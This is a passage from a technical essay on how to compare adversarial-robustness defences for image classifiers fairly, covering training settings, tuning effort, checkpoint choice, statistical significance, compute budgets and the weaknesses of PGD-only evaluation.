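Starting weights matter for a similar reason. A defence that starts from a network already trained on unaltered images benefits from that network's clean accuracy and earlier training. Some defences get the same help indirectly from a second, teacher network. LBGAT, which Waseda and colleagues include in their comparison, trains a ResNet-18 teacher on unaltered images and pulls the defended network's predictions on attacked images towards the teacher's. The simplest fair arrangement is to start both defences from random weights. If the penalty only works from a pre-trained network, adversarial training should start from the same pre-trained weights, and any data used to train them counts as training data for both defences.

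### Training data and synthetic images

Extra data improves robustness by itself, so a defence trained on it can score higher without being a better method. Bunzel notes that RobustBench records whether each model used additional data. This yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a model trained on a few thousand more photographs from one trained on millions more.

Synthetic images have made the problem worse. According to Pan and Yao, the leading models increasingly depend on hundreds of millions of images from generative models. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network trained on a new generated image at every step has much less opportunity to overfit. But with enough generated images, some may closely resemble test images, and then the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar images. Pan and Yao warn that this may inflate robustness scores, citing their earlier work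 on RobustBench. The worry is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the leaderboard's progress is spurious.

A fair comparison trains both defences on the same real and synthetic images, in the same proportions. Even then, one defence may benefit more from the synthetic images than the other. For example, the robustness term of TRADES doesn't use labels, so wrongly labelled synthetic images may harm TRADES less than they harm ordinary PGD training. Both defences therefore also need to be trained without synthetic images before a conclusion is extended to the original training set.

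Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, is another source of extra data. The usual recipe for CIFAR-10 pads each image by four pixels, crops it at random and flips it horizontally half the time. If one defence gets a stronger recipe, it trains on more varied data, and the comparison is as unfair as if that defence had been given extra images.

### Weight decay and the rest of the schedule

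Pang and colleagues tabulated the training settings of 21 published adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, was 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

Weight decay can change robust accuracy by more than many new defences claim to improve it. When Pang and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 with PGD and changed only the weight decay, accuracy under PGD-10 was 49.5% at 0.0001 and 56.6% at 0.0005. Under AutoAttack the difference was 5.8 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed, from 85.9% to 86.1%, so measuring it alone would not have shown that one network was badly trained.

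Their results also show how such a mismatch can reverse a ranking. These are accuracies under AutoAttack for the same network:

| Weight decay | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

TRADES is ahead in both rows, but PGD training at 0.0005 beats TRADES at 0.0002 by 1.3 points. The original TRADES code used 0.0002, while the PGD baseline that later benchmarks found to be as good as TRADES used 0.0005. Running each method from its original code would therefore have wrongly ranked PGD training above TRADES here.

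Other settings have effects of similar size. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 without changing the learning rate lowered PGD-10 accuracy on WideResNet-34-10 from 56.6% to 50.2%. Multiplying the learning rate by four as well brought it back to 55.5%. While PGD generates the training examples, the batch normalisation layers can use either averages from the current batch or running averages from earlier batches. Across six networks, using the running averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and left robust accuracy about the same.

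Giving every defence identical settings can be unfair because some settings interact with the defence. The optimiser is the clearest case. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam to make their gradient penalty work at all. Pang and colleagues found that Adam lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on ResNet-18 from 48.5% to 44.0%, at least with their learning-rate schedule. Using Adam for both defences therefore puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, while the penalty may fail if both use ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Weight decay also interacts with the activation function. With some of the activations they tried, Pang and colleagues had to cut weight decay to a tenth of its usual value to avoid much worse results.

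Both defences should use the same data, augmentation, network size and threat model. The optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and strength of the defence should be tuned separately for each, with equal effort.

### The FastAT Benchmark and weight averaging

The most thorough attempt to hold settings constant is the FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao released in April 2026. They reimplemented over twenty methods in one codebase, most of them faster forms of adversarial training, and trained them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Every method uses ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets and a close variant of it on Tiny-ImageNet. Training always lasts 100 epochs, with a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005 and no external or synthetic data. Pan and Yao run each method with three random seeds and report clean accuracy, accuracy under several attacks,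 training time and memory use.

Using a shared training recipe removes most of the differences that Pang and colleagues catalogued, but the recipe may still suit some methods better than others. For example, NuAT came close to the top on CIFAR-10 but did worse than almost every other method on Tiny-ImageNet. Its penalty may not work on harder data, or the recipe may have needed adjusting, and a benchmark with fixed settings can't show which explanation is right.

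Pan and Yao also apply two general-purpose techniques. One is label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The other is weight averaging. The training program keeps a second copy of the network and updates it after each step:

averaged weights ← 0.9995 · averaged weights + 0.0005 · current weights

Evaluation uses the averaged copy. With this decay rate, the average reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10, which smooths out fluctuations from individual steps.

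According to the paper, both techniques apply to every method and so give none of them an advantage. The results for PGD training contradict this. Pan and Yao list it twice, as PGD-AT and as PGD-AT-WA, which they describe as PGD training with weight averaging:

| CIFAR-10, mean of three runs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.35% | 44.33% |
| PGD-AT-WA | 82.36% | 50.49% |

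If every method used averaging, these two rows would describe the same procedure. They differ by 6.2 points under AutoAttack, and the standard deviations between runs are only 0.08 and 0.15, so chance is not a credible explanation. The first row was almost certainly trained without averaging. The project page by Pan and Yao shows that each method loads its own configuration file alongside a shared one, so settings can differ between methods. Anyone who relies on these numbers should check the two PGD configuration files for averaging and any other differences.

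The main conclusion changes depending on whether the baseline is PGD-AT or PGD-AT-WA. Of the 19 other methods in the CIFAR-10 results, 15 score higher than PGD-AT under AutoAttack, one by only 0.01 points, but none scores higher than PGD-AT-WA. Whether single-step training beats PGD training therefore depends on a technique unrelated to the number of attack steps.

Applying the same techniques to every defence may also favour some of them, because the gain from averaging varies. Waseda and colleagues found that it added 1.3 points of AutoAttack accuracy to AR-AT on ResNet-18 and 3.3 points on WideResNet-34-10. Label smoothing could have uneven effects as well. It changes the scale of the logits, which affects the size of the input gradient, so smoothing may affect a gradient penalty differently from PGD training. Pang and colleagues found that mild smoothing helped PGD training a little,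 but they recommend careful evaluation because it can mask gradients. It is safest to train each defence with and without averaging, and to leave out label smoothing unless it is part of the defence.

### Equal tuning

People who propose a defence tend to spend much more time tuning it than tuning the baseline, which can distort the result even when they act in good faith.

The comparison by Waseda and colleagues is an example of unequal tuning. For AR-AT, they tried five penalty strengths on each of two networks, several weightings of the clean and adversarial losses, and different choices of which layers to penalise. They ran most of the competing methods from public code with default settings and copied other results from the original papers. Their PGD baseline on ResNet-18 scored 42.4% under AutoAttack, while Pang and colleagues' PGD baseline scored 48.5% on the same type of network without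 extra data.

AR-AT scored 49.0% on that network, 6.6 points above the first PGD training baseline and 0.5 above the second. On WideResNet-34-10 it scored 50.8%, which is above the baseline that Waseda and colleagues trained (46.3%) but below the one from Pang and colleagues (52.2%). Comparing numbers across two papers is imprecise because the code and checkpoint rules differ, but AR-AT's advantage in robust accuracy appears to depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Its advantage in clean accuracy is about five points on either network and holds with both baselines.

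Equal tuning means giving each defence the same number of trials and scoring every trial with the same attack on the same validation images, which are not used in training or in the final test. The range for each setting should be wide enough that the best value doesn't fall at its edge. A defence with more settings to tune gets no extra trials, because being harder to tune is a real disadvantage for whoever uses it. Trials of different defences can take very different amounts of computation, so the total computation counted for each defence has to include its trials.

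Even well-organised tuning favours whichever defence gets more trials. If ten settings of a defence are equally good and random variation between training runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the ten will score about 0.8 points above their average by luck. Retraining the winning setting with new seeds removes this advantage, and only the new runs should enter the comparison.

### Choosing the checkpoint

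Robust accuracy often peaks during adversarial training and then declines while the training loss continues to improve, so the result depends on which checkpoint, or saved version of the network, is tested. The choice of checkpoint can affect the result as much as the defence itself. Pang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which stopping PGD training early matched nearly all the improvements reported for later methods. If one defence is tested at its best checkpoint and the other at its last, the difference between their scores may mostly reflect the choice of checkpoint.

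Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and, for every method, keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them. This is much better than choosing on the test set, which would inflate the test score, but using the same rule for every method can still favour one type of defence.

If a network's gradients begin to mislead PGD at epoch 60, PGD-10 is roughly accurate before then and might measure 48% accuracy. Afterwards, true robustness falls, but PGD-10 finds fewer of the adversarial examples, so measured accuracy rises to 52%. The rule therefore selects a masked checkpoint over the 59 sound ones. In a run without masking, the same rule selects a checkpoint that is among the best. PGD-10 thus inflates the first defence's result both by favouring a masked checkpoint and by overestimating that checkpoint's robustness.

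Something like this seems to have happened in the benchmark. ELLE's three CIFAR-10 runs averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27, so one run must have scored about 3% and the other two must have averaged about 47%. Under PGD-10, the mean was 50.74% and the standard deviation was 3.46, so no run can have scored below 46.7%. In one run, the rule had selected a network with almost no robustness as the best checkpoint.

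The same problem affects tuning, in a milder form. Pang and colleagues tested a variant of PGD training that ends the inner search early once it has fooled the network. One schedule for stopping early raised clean accuracy by four points and barely changed PGD-10 accuracy, which fell from 53.6% to 53.2%. Anyone selecting on those two numbers would have adopted the schedule, even though it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points.

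One remedy is to save checkpoints at regular intervals and score them all with AutoAttack on the validation images. Shortlisting them with PGD-10 first would bring back the bias towards checkpoints with masked gradients. If running AutoAttack on every checkpoint takes too much computation, researchers can fix the epoch in advance and test the averaged weights at that point. This sacrifices some accuracy, but it doesn't favour checkpoints with masked gradients. The same rule has to apply to both defences, and it should be chosen before the first training run.

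### Models with unequal clean accuracy

If defence A has 91% clean and 51% robust accuracy, and defence B has 85% and 55%, neither is plainly better. They may differ only in how they balance clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Most defences have a setting that shifts this balance, such as ε in adversarial training, β in TRADES or the weight on a gradient penalty. A fair comparison therefore covers the pairs of accuracies each defence can reach as this setting varies.

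To compare two defences, A and B, one trains each at several strengths, with everything else tuned as before, and plots robust accuracy against clean accuracy to get a curve for each. If A's curve lies above B's throughout the range of clean accuracy they share, A is the better defence in that range. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much clean accuracy the user needs.

Waseda and colleagues give a small example on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10. TRADES-AWP is TRADES with an added step that perturbs the network's weights during training.

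| Defence | Training ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-AT | 8/255 | 90.81% | 51.19% |
| AR-AT | 9/255 | 89.83% | 52.60% |
| TRADES-AWP | 4/255 | 89.36% | 50.67% |
| TRADES-AWP | 5/255 | 87.76% | 52.63% |
| TRADES-AWP | 6/255 | 86.79% | 53.92% |
| TRADES-AWP | 8/255 | 84.88% | 55.35% |

TRADES-AWP is 4.2 points more robust than AR-AT when both use their default ε of 8/255, and AR-AT is 5.9 points more accurate on unaltered images. The rows for other values of ε are more informative. AR-AT at 9/255 beats TRADES-AWP at 4/255 on both measures, and it matches the robustness of TRADES-AWP at 5/255 with two more points of clean accuracy. So AR-AT is better for a user who wants clean accuracy near 90%. The table has no AR-AT result with at least 54% robust accuracy, so comparing the methods for a user who wants that much robustness would require training AR-AT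 at larger values of ε.

Many papers avoid the curve by reducing the two accuracies to one number. Waseda and colleagues add them together. The sum has a hidden assumption. If an attacker alters a share q of the images that a classifier receives, its expected accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

Ranking by the sum of clean and robust accuracy is the same as setting q to 0.5. In their longer comparison, AR-AT with weight averaging comes first with 90.06% clean and 54.03% robust accuracy, a sum of 144.09. A variant of TRADES-AWP comes second with 86.10% and 57.10%, a sum of 143.20. The order reverses when q exceeds about 0.56. Few deployed classifiers face such a high share of attacked images, but the operator of a security system may care only about those images, which makes q equal to 1. Bunzel argues for reporting both accuracies without combining them, which seems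 right given how easily the order changes.

The curve should also include a strength of zero, which is an undefended network trained with the same recipe. Papers often leave this out. Bunzel matched 184 robust models to undefended networks, but for 94 of them no accuracy was available for the exact design, so Bunzel used a related design instead. Even where the design matched, the undefended figure came from someone else's training recipe. The gaps Bunzel reports therefore combine the defence's effect on accuracy with the effect of differences in training. One additional run in the original experiment would have avoided this.

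### Seeds and significance

A robust accuracy measured on a finite test set has a sampling error. For n images and a true accuracy p, the standard error is

√( p · (1 − p) / n )

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on 1,000 images. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, or about 3 points for a result on 1,000 images. Many published defences differ by less than that.

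When two models face the same test images, however, treating their scores as independent wastes information. Most images are either easy for both models or hard for both, and these say nothing about which model is better. Only the images on which the models disagree do. Take an example with 10,000 images, where "right" means that the model classifies the image correctly under every attack:

| | B right | B wrong |
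|---|---|---|
| A right | 4,450 | 600 |
| A wrong | 500 | 4,450 |

Model A scores 50.5% and model B 49.5%. The unpaired calculation divides the difference of 1 point by its standard error, √2 × 0.5 or 0.71 points, and gets z = 1.4. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six if the models were equally good. The paired calculation, known as McNemar's test, uses only the 1,100 disagreements. With equally good models, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, so

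z = (600 − 500) / √(600 + 500) ≈ 3.0

Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 400 comparisons. The same data therefore give weak or strong evidence depending on the test. The paired test requires the outcome for each image, which most papers don't publish, so whoever runs the comparison should save it. Even the paired test gives weak evidence when the test set is small. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, 60 disagreements favour A and 50 favour B, and z falls to about 1.0.

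Both calculations compare two particular trained networks. A claim about two defences must also hold for networks trained in the same way with different random seeds, and neither z accounts for that variation. Waseda and colleagues trained AR-AT five times and found a standard deviation of about 0.5 points under AutoAttack on both networks. If A and B each vary by that much and each was trained once, variation between training runs alone gives their difference a standard error of 0.7 points. Combining this with the 0.33 points from the paired test gives about 0.8, which reduces z from 3.0 to about 1.3. With five runs of each defence and the same average gap, z would be about 2.2. Beyond a certain point, adding training runs therefore improves the comparison more than adding test images.

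Three seeds, as in the FastAT Benchmark, are enough to show that a method is erratic but give only a rough estimate of how erratic. They are also too few to detect rare failures reliably. If a method collapses in one run out of ten, about the worst rate Li and colleagues found for TRADES with β = 6, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will collapse. With ten runs, the chance is still 35%.

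When a run collapses, the average can mislead. ELLE's mean of 32.46%, for example, is not representative of any of its three networks. Listing every run is more honest than averaging over the failure or discarding it. If users could detect a collapse on validation data and retrain, the comparison may allow retraining too, provided that the rule was fixed beforehand and applies to every defence, and that the discarded runs count towards the training compute.

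## Matching the cost of training

Two defences can train for the same number of epochs and differ almost fourfold in training time. In the FastAT Benchmark, Pan and Yao train every method for 100 epochs, but on CIFAR-10 the fastest takes 1,824 seconds of GPU time and the slowest takes 7,027. Matching epochs only equalises how often the network trains on each image. The computation needed each time can still differ, and adversarial training runs an attack every time.

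The computation per epoch can vary even within the same defence. For its ImageNet experiments, *Generalist++* (2025) saves computation by cutting the training attack from ten PGD steps to three, and doubles the number of epochs. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train on unaltered images first and switch to adversarial training partway through, keeping the total number of epochs the same. They report that this reduces training computation by 8 to 25%. If a paper describes either procedure only as "100 epochs of adversarial training", readers can't work out how much computation it used.

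### Passes, GPU time, memory and energy

The simplest alternative is to count passes, where a pass is one forward or one backward computation through the network. This requires only a description of the algorithm. A finer measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the compute needed to attack language models, prefers FLOPs because they don't depend on the GPU or on how the software groups its work. Multiplying FLOPs by a factor for the hardware gives energy or GPU hours.

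This conversion preserves the ranking of two defences only if both use the hardware equally well, which isn't guaranteed. For example, the steps of a PGD attack must run one after another, while computing a penalty may involve more time moving data in and out of memory. It is therefore best to set the budget in passes or FLOPs and also report the GPU time of both defences on the same machine.

Memory matters mainly as a limit, because a method that doesn't fit on the available GPU can't run without changes. The slowest methods don't always need the most memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan and Yao measured 4.47 GB for PGD training and 18.57 GB for FGSM-PGI, a single-step method that reuses information from earlier attacks. FGSM-PGI took less than half as long as PGD training, but it wouldn't fit on a 16 GB card.

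Training with a penalty can also be slow. GradAlign, which adds a penalty to single-step training, took 35,944 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 28,575 seconds for PGD training.

### Counting passes and checking the count

Ordinary training takes two passes per batch, a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to find its derivatives with respect to the weights. Each PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass to find the input gradient. Training with k steps of PGD therefore takes

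2k + 2 passes per batch

This gives 4 passes for one step (PGD-1), 8 for PGD-3 and 22 for PGD-10.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count 5 passes for their penalty on the size of the input gradient. They give only the total, but it plausibly consists of one forward pass, one backward pass for the input gradient, and the equivalent of three more for the last stage of double backpropagation, which goes back through both of those computations.

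They also timed each kind of training on eight V100 GPUs, using a Swin Transformer, a large modern image network. The last column divides each time by the corresponding number of passes.

| Training | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.749 | 0.375 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.848 | 0.370 |
| PGD-3 | 8 | 2.943 | 0.368 |

The time per pass varies by less than 2%, so counting passes works very well here. By either measure, the penalty takes about 63% as much computation per batch as PGD-3. The training recipes use batches of 532 images for the penalty and 512 for adversarial training. If the timings used these batch sizes, the penalty takes slightly less time per image, 60% of that for PGD-3.

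Estimates of training time based on pass counts can also be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues measured 19.25 seconds for an epoch of ordinary training and 123.85 seconds for an epoch with 20-step PGD, which is 6.4 times as long. Counting passes would give a ratio of 21, because 20-step PGD takes 42 passes and ordinary training takes 2.

Part of the error arises because passes differ in how much work they involve. Bartoldson and colleagues explain that a backward pass for the weights takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass, while a backward pass for the pixels alone takes about the same number as a forward pass. Ordinary training therefore costs 3 forward passes, and each attack step costs 2. For TRADES with ten attack steps, they add up the following costs, in forward passes:

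- 20 for the ten attack steps
- 1 for the prediction on the unaltered image, which the attack needs for comparison
- 2 to compute the loss on the original and attacked images
- 4 to differentiate that loss with respect to the weights

The total is equivalent to 27 forward passes, or nine times the compute of ordinary training. By the same method, plain 20-step PGD training takes as much compute as 43 forward passes, or about 14 times as much as ordinary training, which is still far more than 6.4 times. The rest of the gap may come from work such as loading and cropping images, which takes the same time regardless of the number of attack steps.

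On the Swin Transformer, PGD-3 took 3.9 times as long as ordinary training, although the FLOP count predicts a ratio of 3. The attack code may have computed derivatives for the weights and then discarded them, which would raise the predicted ratio to 4. If so, more efficient code could cut PGD-3 to about 2.25 seconds per batch, and the penalty would then take 82% as long as PGD-3 instead of 63%. GPU times are comparable only if the code for both defences is reasonably efficient.

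The relative overhead of a penalty also depends on the training method it is added to. *TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) penalises a combination of the network's derivatives and an estimate of how the density of the training data changes around each image. Its derivative penalty adds 145% to ordinary training but only 17% to 27% to adversarial training, because the attack already accounts for most of the computation. A reported overhead of "about 20%" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the baseline.

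### An equal-budget comparison

If one unit is the compute needed for one pass per batch for one epoch, the gradient penalty uses 5 units per epoch, or 500 units for 100 epochs. The same compute is enough for 62.5 epochs of PGD-3.

| Training | Units per epoch | Epochs for 500 units | Epochs for 800 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 100 | 160 |
| PGD-1 | 4 | 125 | 200 |
| PGD-2 | 6 | 83 | 133 |
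| PGD-3 | 8 | 62.5 | 100 |

Using measured seconds instead of passes changes the result very little. Training with the penalty for 100 epochs takes as long as 62.8 epochs of PGD-3.

In their main comparison, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues train both defences for 100 epochs, which takes 500 units of compute for the penalty and 800 for PGD-3. The penalty comes within a few points of adversarial training in robust accuracy. It reaches over 90% of the robustness with about 60% of the compute, which is good evidence that it is efficient. The comparison doesn't show which defence is better at equal compute, because it includes neither PGD-3 at 500 units nor the penalty at 800.

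They interpret the result to mean that adversarial training uses 40% of its budget to gain the last few points of robustness. That would be true only if adversarial training with 60% of the budget did no better than the penalty. But a run of 62.5 epochs might be nearly as robust as one of 100, in which case adversarial training would be more robust than the penalty at both budgets. Or the shorter run might lose more than the few points that separate the defences, in which case the penalty would be more robust at 500 units.

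Testing this requires a new, shorter run with the whole learning-rate schedule compressed into 62.5 epochs. Both of their recipes lower the learning rate along a cosine curve that ends at epoch 100, so at epoch 62 of the original run, the PGD-3 network's learning rate is still about 30% of its peak. A network stopped at that point is usually worse than one that has finished its schedule.

A fair comparison should also allow adversarial training any split of its 500 units between attack steps and epochs. PGD-2 allows a third more epochs than PGD-3 but uses a weaker attack, and it isn't obvious which is better. PGD-1 allows twice as many epochs as PGD-3, but long runs of single-step training are prone to catastrophic overfitting. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used single-step training with a random start on the same network, it collapsed after epoch 43. By epoch 57, the network had 52%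 accuracy under the single-step attack and under 10% under 100-step PGD. A run of 125 epochs would probably need a safeguard such as GradAlign, whose computation would have to count towards the 500 units.

The reverse match trains with the penalty for 160 epochs, which takes as much compute as 100 epochs of PGD-3. This tests whether the larger budget lets the penalty catch up. The closest published result is from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who trained their original network for 30 more epochs with a stronger penalty. This brought the total to 650 units of compute and made the network about one point more robust. Because the penalty's strength and the length of training changed together, the result doesn't show what longer training would do by itself.

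### One budget or a curve

Comparing defences at a single training budget takes little computation and shows which does better for someone with that budget. However, the result may change at a different budget. One defence may learn quickly and then stop improving, while another starts slowly but ends up performing better.

The alternative is to train each defence at several compute budgets and plot robust accuracy against training compute. With budgets of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 units, two defences and three seeds, this takes 24 runs and 18,000 units. A comparison at 800 units alone takes six runs and 4,800 units. The extra runs show whether the curves cross and how much compute each defence needs to reach a given robustness.

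Pan and Yao plot AutoAttack accuracy against training time, but they show only one training length for each method. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS-CS, a single-step method, reaches 48.6% in 1,824 seconds. PGD training with weight averaging reaches 50.5% in 7,027 seconds. They conclude that good single-step methods can match PGD training in a fraction of the time. But PGD training could run for 26 epochs in 1,824 seconds, and the benchmark doesn't include such a run. Some of the time saved may therefore come from doing less training, which PGD training could do too.

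If a full curve takes too much compute, comparing the defences at two budgets is a reasonable compromise. For the gradient penalty and PGD-3, these could be the 500 and 800 units of the published comparison, since two of the four results needed already exist. If one defence does better at both budgets, it is probably better at budgets in between. If a different defence does better at each, the curves cross between the two budgets.

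### Robust overfitting

Running adversarial training for longer can make the network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the original PGD training experiment on CIFAR-10 and tested the network throughout training. Its accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. They called this decline robust overfitting.

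The decline was much larger on ImageNet. When Rice and colleagues continued training a public network that was robust to ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, its accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting also affects multi-step training, and the network gets worse on new images gradually rather than collapsing suddenly.

Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18. Networks trained to the end with cutout (which blanks out part of each image) or mixup (which blends pairs of images) reached about 51% robust accuracy, and those trained with penalties on the weights reached 45 to 47%. Stopping early, using 1,000 held-out images to choose the checkpoint, gave 53.1%. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images did clearly better, at 59.8%. These figures were measured with the PGD-10 attack, so they are upper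 bounds on the true robust accuracy.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of defences. The published accuracy for TRADES, 56.6% under 20-step PGD, came from a checkpoint partway through training. Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint for plain PGD training in the same way and got 57.7%, using the same attack and the same kind of network. In their own run of TRADES, accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end. Stopping only one of these methods early could shift the comparison by six points or more.

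Both kinds of defence must therefore be allowed to stop early, and the budget should be a maximum that neither has to use up. If adversarial training does best after 400 of its 800 units, the network from that point should be used in the comparison, but all the training needed to find it still counts. If the rule is to stop after 20 epochs without improvement, those 20 epochs count too. When the budget is a maximum, a curve of robustness against budget can flatten but shouldn't fall, apart from random variation between runs.

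A penalty run needs the same treatment even if its robustness never declines, because we can't know in advance that it won't. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse over 100 epochs in the experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, but that is weak evidence that it wouldn't collapse over 160 epochs or on a smaller dataset.

### How robustness grows with compute

Synthetic images make robust overfitting much less likely. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their largest CIFAR-10 network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. That equals 10,000 ordinary epochs, but the network saw each synthetic image only once or twice. With this much data, they could study how robustness changes with the amount of computation.

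They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted the loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked test images, to this formula:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. E is the part of the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

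Training takes about 7,822 · N · D FLOPs, where N is the size of the network and D is the number of images, so a larger network means fewer images for a fixed compute budget. With good synthetic images, the predicted best split has N growing as compute to the power 0.48 and D as compute to the power 0.52. Ten times the compute is therefore best used to train a network about 3 times as large on about 3.3 times as many images.

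By this measure, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training compute. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same number of FLOPs, was about one point more robust under AutoAttack. The exact size matters less near the best value, where halving the network adds only about 10% to the compute needed to reach the same loss.

These results complicate the usual advice to train both defences on the same network. The gradient penalty takes 5 passes where ten-step PGD takes 22, so the same compute could train a network about four times as large with the gradient penalty, on the same number of images. Keeping the network fixed isolates the effect of the defence, but it rules out using the saved compute for a larger network. Testing both defences on two or three sizes of network, with equal total compute, would show whether this matters.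 The scaling law can't answer this question, because Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it only to ten-step TRADES on one family of networks, and there seems to be no equivalent for gradient penalties.

The law also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOPs, hundreds of millions of times the compute of their largest run. An extrapolation that long is very uncertain, but it suggests that a comparison on a small compute budget may miss differences in the accuracy at which each defence levels off.

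*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trains spam classifiers of different sizes on adversarial examples and measures how much compute each needs before a strong attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. The required compute grows as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. When the training used a weaker attack, models of every size failed to reach the target. The exponent probably doesn't carry over to image classifiers, since the attacks replace words or parts of words instead of shifting pixels. But the failure with the weaker attack suggests that if PGD training uses fewer steps to save compute, extra epochs may not make up for the weaker attack.

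### Costs outside the training run

Published figures for training compute usually cover a single run, but some defences need a lot of computation beforehand, and pre-training is often the largest part of it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started both defences from a public network that someone else had trained on unaltered images, which cut each run from 300 epochs to 100, or from about three weeks to one. If the pre-training took 300 epochs at two passes per batch, including it would add 600 units to each defence, for totals of 1,100 for the penalty and 1,400 for adversarial training. The penalty would then use 79% as much compute as adversarial training instead of 63%. Users who can download a suitable network may leave pre-training out of the comparison, but those with an unusual dataset may have to do it themselves.

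Tuning can take more compute than everything else combined. Ten full-length trials of the gradient penalty followed by a final run take 5,500 units, while a single run of PGD-3 with known settings takes 800. Someone who repeats a published recipe needs only the final run, but moving the defence to a new network may require repeating the trials. A comparison should therefore report the compute used both for the final run alone and in total, including tuning.

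Some defences also train a helper model. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the compute for this separately from the compute per epoch, and it is small, at 0.54 GPU hours for the ImageNet version. The TASER penalty needs a model of the training data's density, which may be a simple formula or a large neural network. Kozyra and Reinert point out that users can sometimes use an existing image generator instead of training a new model.

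The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues leaves out the compute needed to generate synthetic images. Their largest run drew on three sets of 100 million images, and the generators took 18 to 20 steps to make each image. That is 5.8 billion steps, each of which runs the generator at least once. Training the classifier on 500 million images took the equivalent of 13.5 billion forward passes. Unless the generator was much smaller than the classifier, making the images added substantially to the total compute. If both defences use the same images, this addition doesn't affect the difference between them, but it makes any saving in training a smaller share of the total.

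Ensembles also need more compute after training, because several networks must process every image. Training one CIFAR-10 network with PGD-3 for 100 epochs takes 50,000 × 100 × 8, or 40 million, single-image passes. An ensemble of four such networks needs three more forward passes per prediction than one network, so after about 13 million predictions, the extra passes outnumber those used to train one member. This may be worthwhile for some users, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies deliberately using extra inference compute to make a model that handles images and text more robust. The fair comparison for a four-network ensemble is then a single network about four times as large, with the same total training budget.

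## Why PGD alone can rank defences wrongly

Testing with PGD alone can rank two defences wrongly even when they share the same data, network and training budget. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, SSAT, a single-step method meant to avoid catastrophic overfitting, has 51.46% accuracy under 50-step PGD, against 46.31% for ordinary PGD training. Under AutoAttack, SSAT falls to 38.33% and PGD training only to 44.33%, so SSAT goes from five points ahead to six points behind. Accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lower AutoAttack figure is closer to the truth for each method.

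Running PGD for longer doesn't expose the problem. Going from 10 to 50 steps lowers SSAT's score by 0.94 points and PGD training's by 2.04, so SSAT's lead grows slightly.

| CIFAR-10, mean of three runs | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | PGD-50 minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.13 |
| PGD training | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 1.98 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.68 |
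| LIET (single-step) | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 5.98 |

PGD overestimates the robustness of all four methods, by 2 to 13 points. Because the error differs between methods, it can change their ranking. LIET leads averaged PGD training by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. Among all 21 entries in the CIFAR-10 results, averaged PGD training ranks eighth under PGD-50 and first under AutoAttack.

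The SSAT reversal depends on the baseline and the dataset. Averaged PGD training beats SSAT under both attacks. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, even plain PGD training beats SSAT under both attacks, and PGD overestimates the robustness of both methods by almost the same amount (4.3 and 4.4 points on CIFAR-100). So PGD's error for a defence on one dataset can't be used to correct that defence's results on another.

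### A fixed step size
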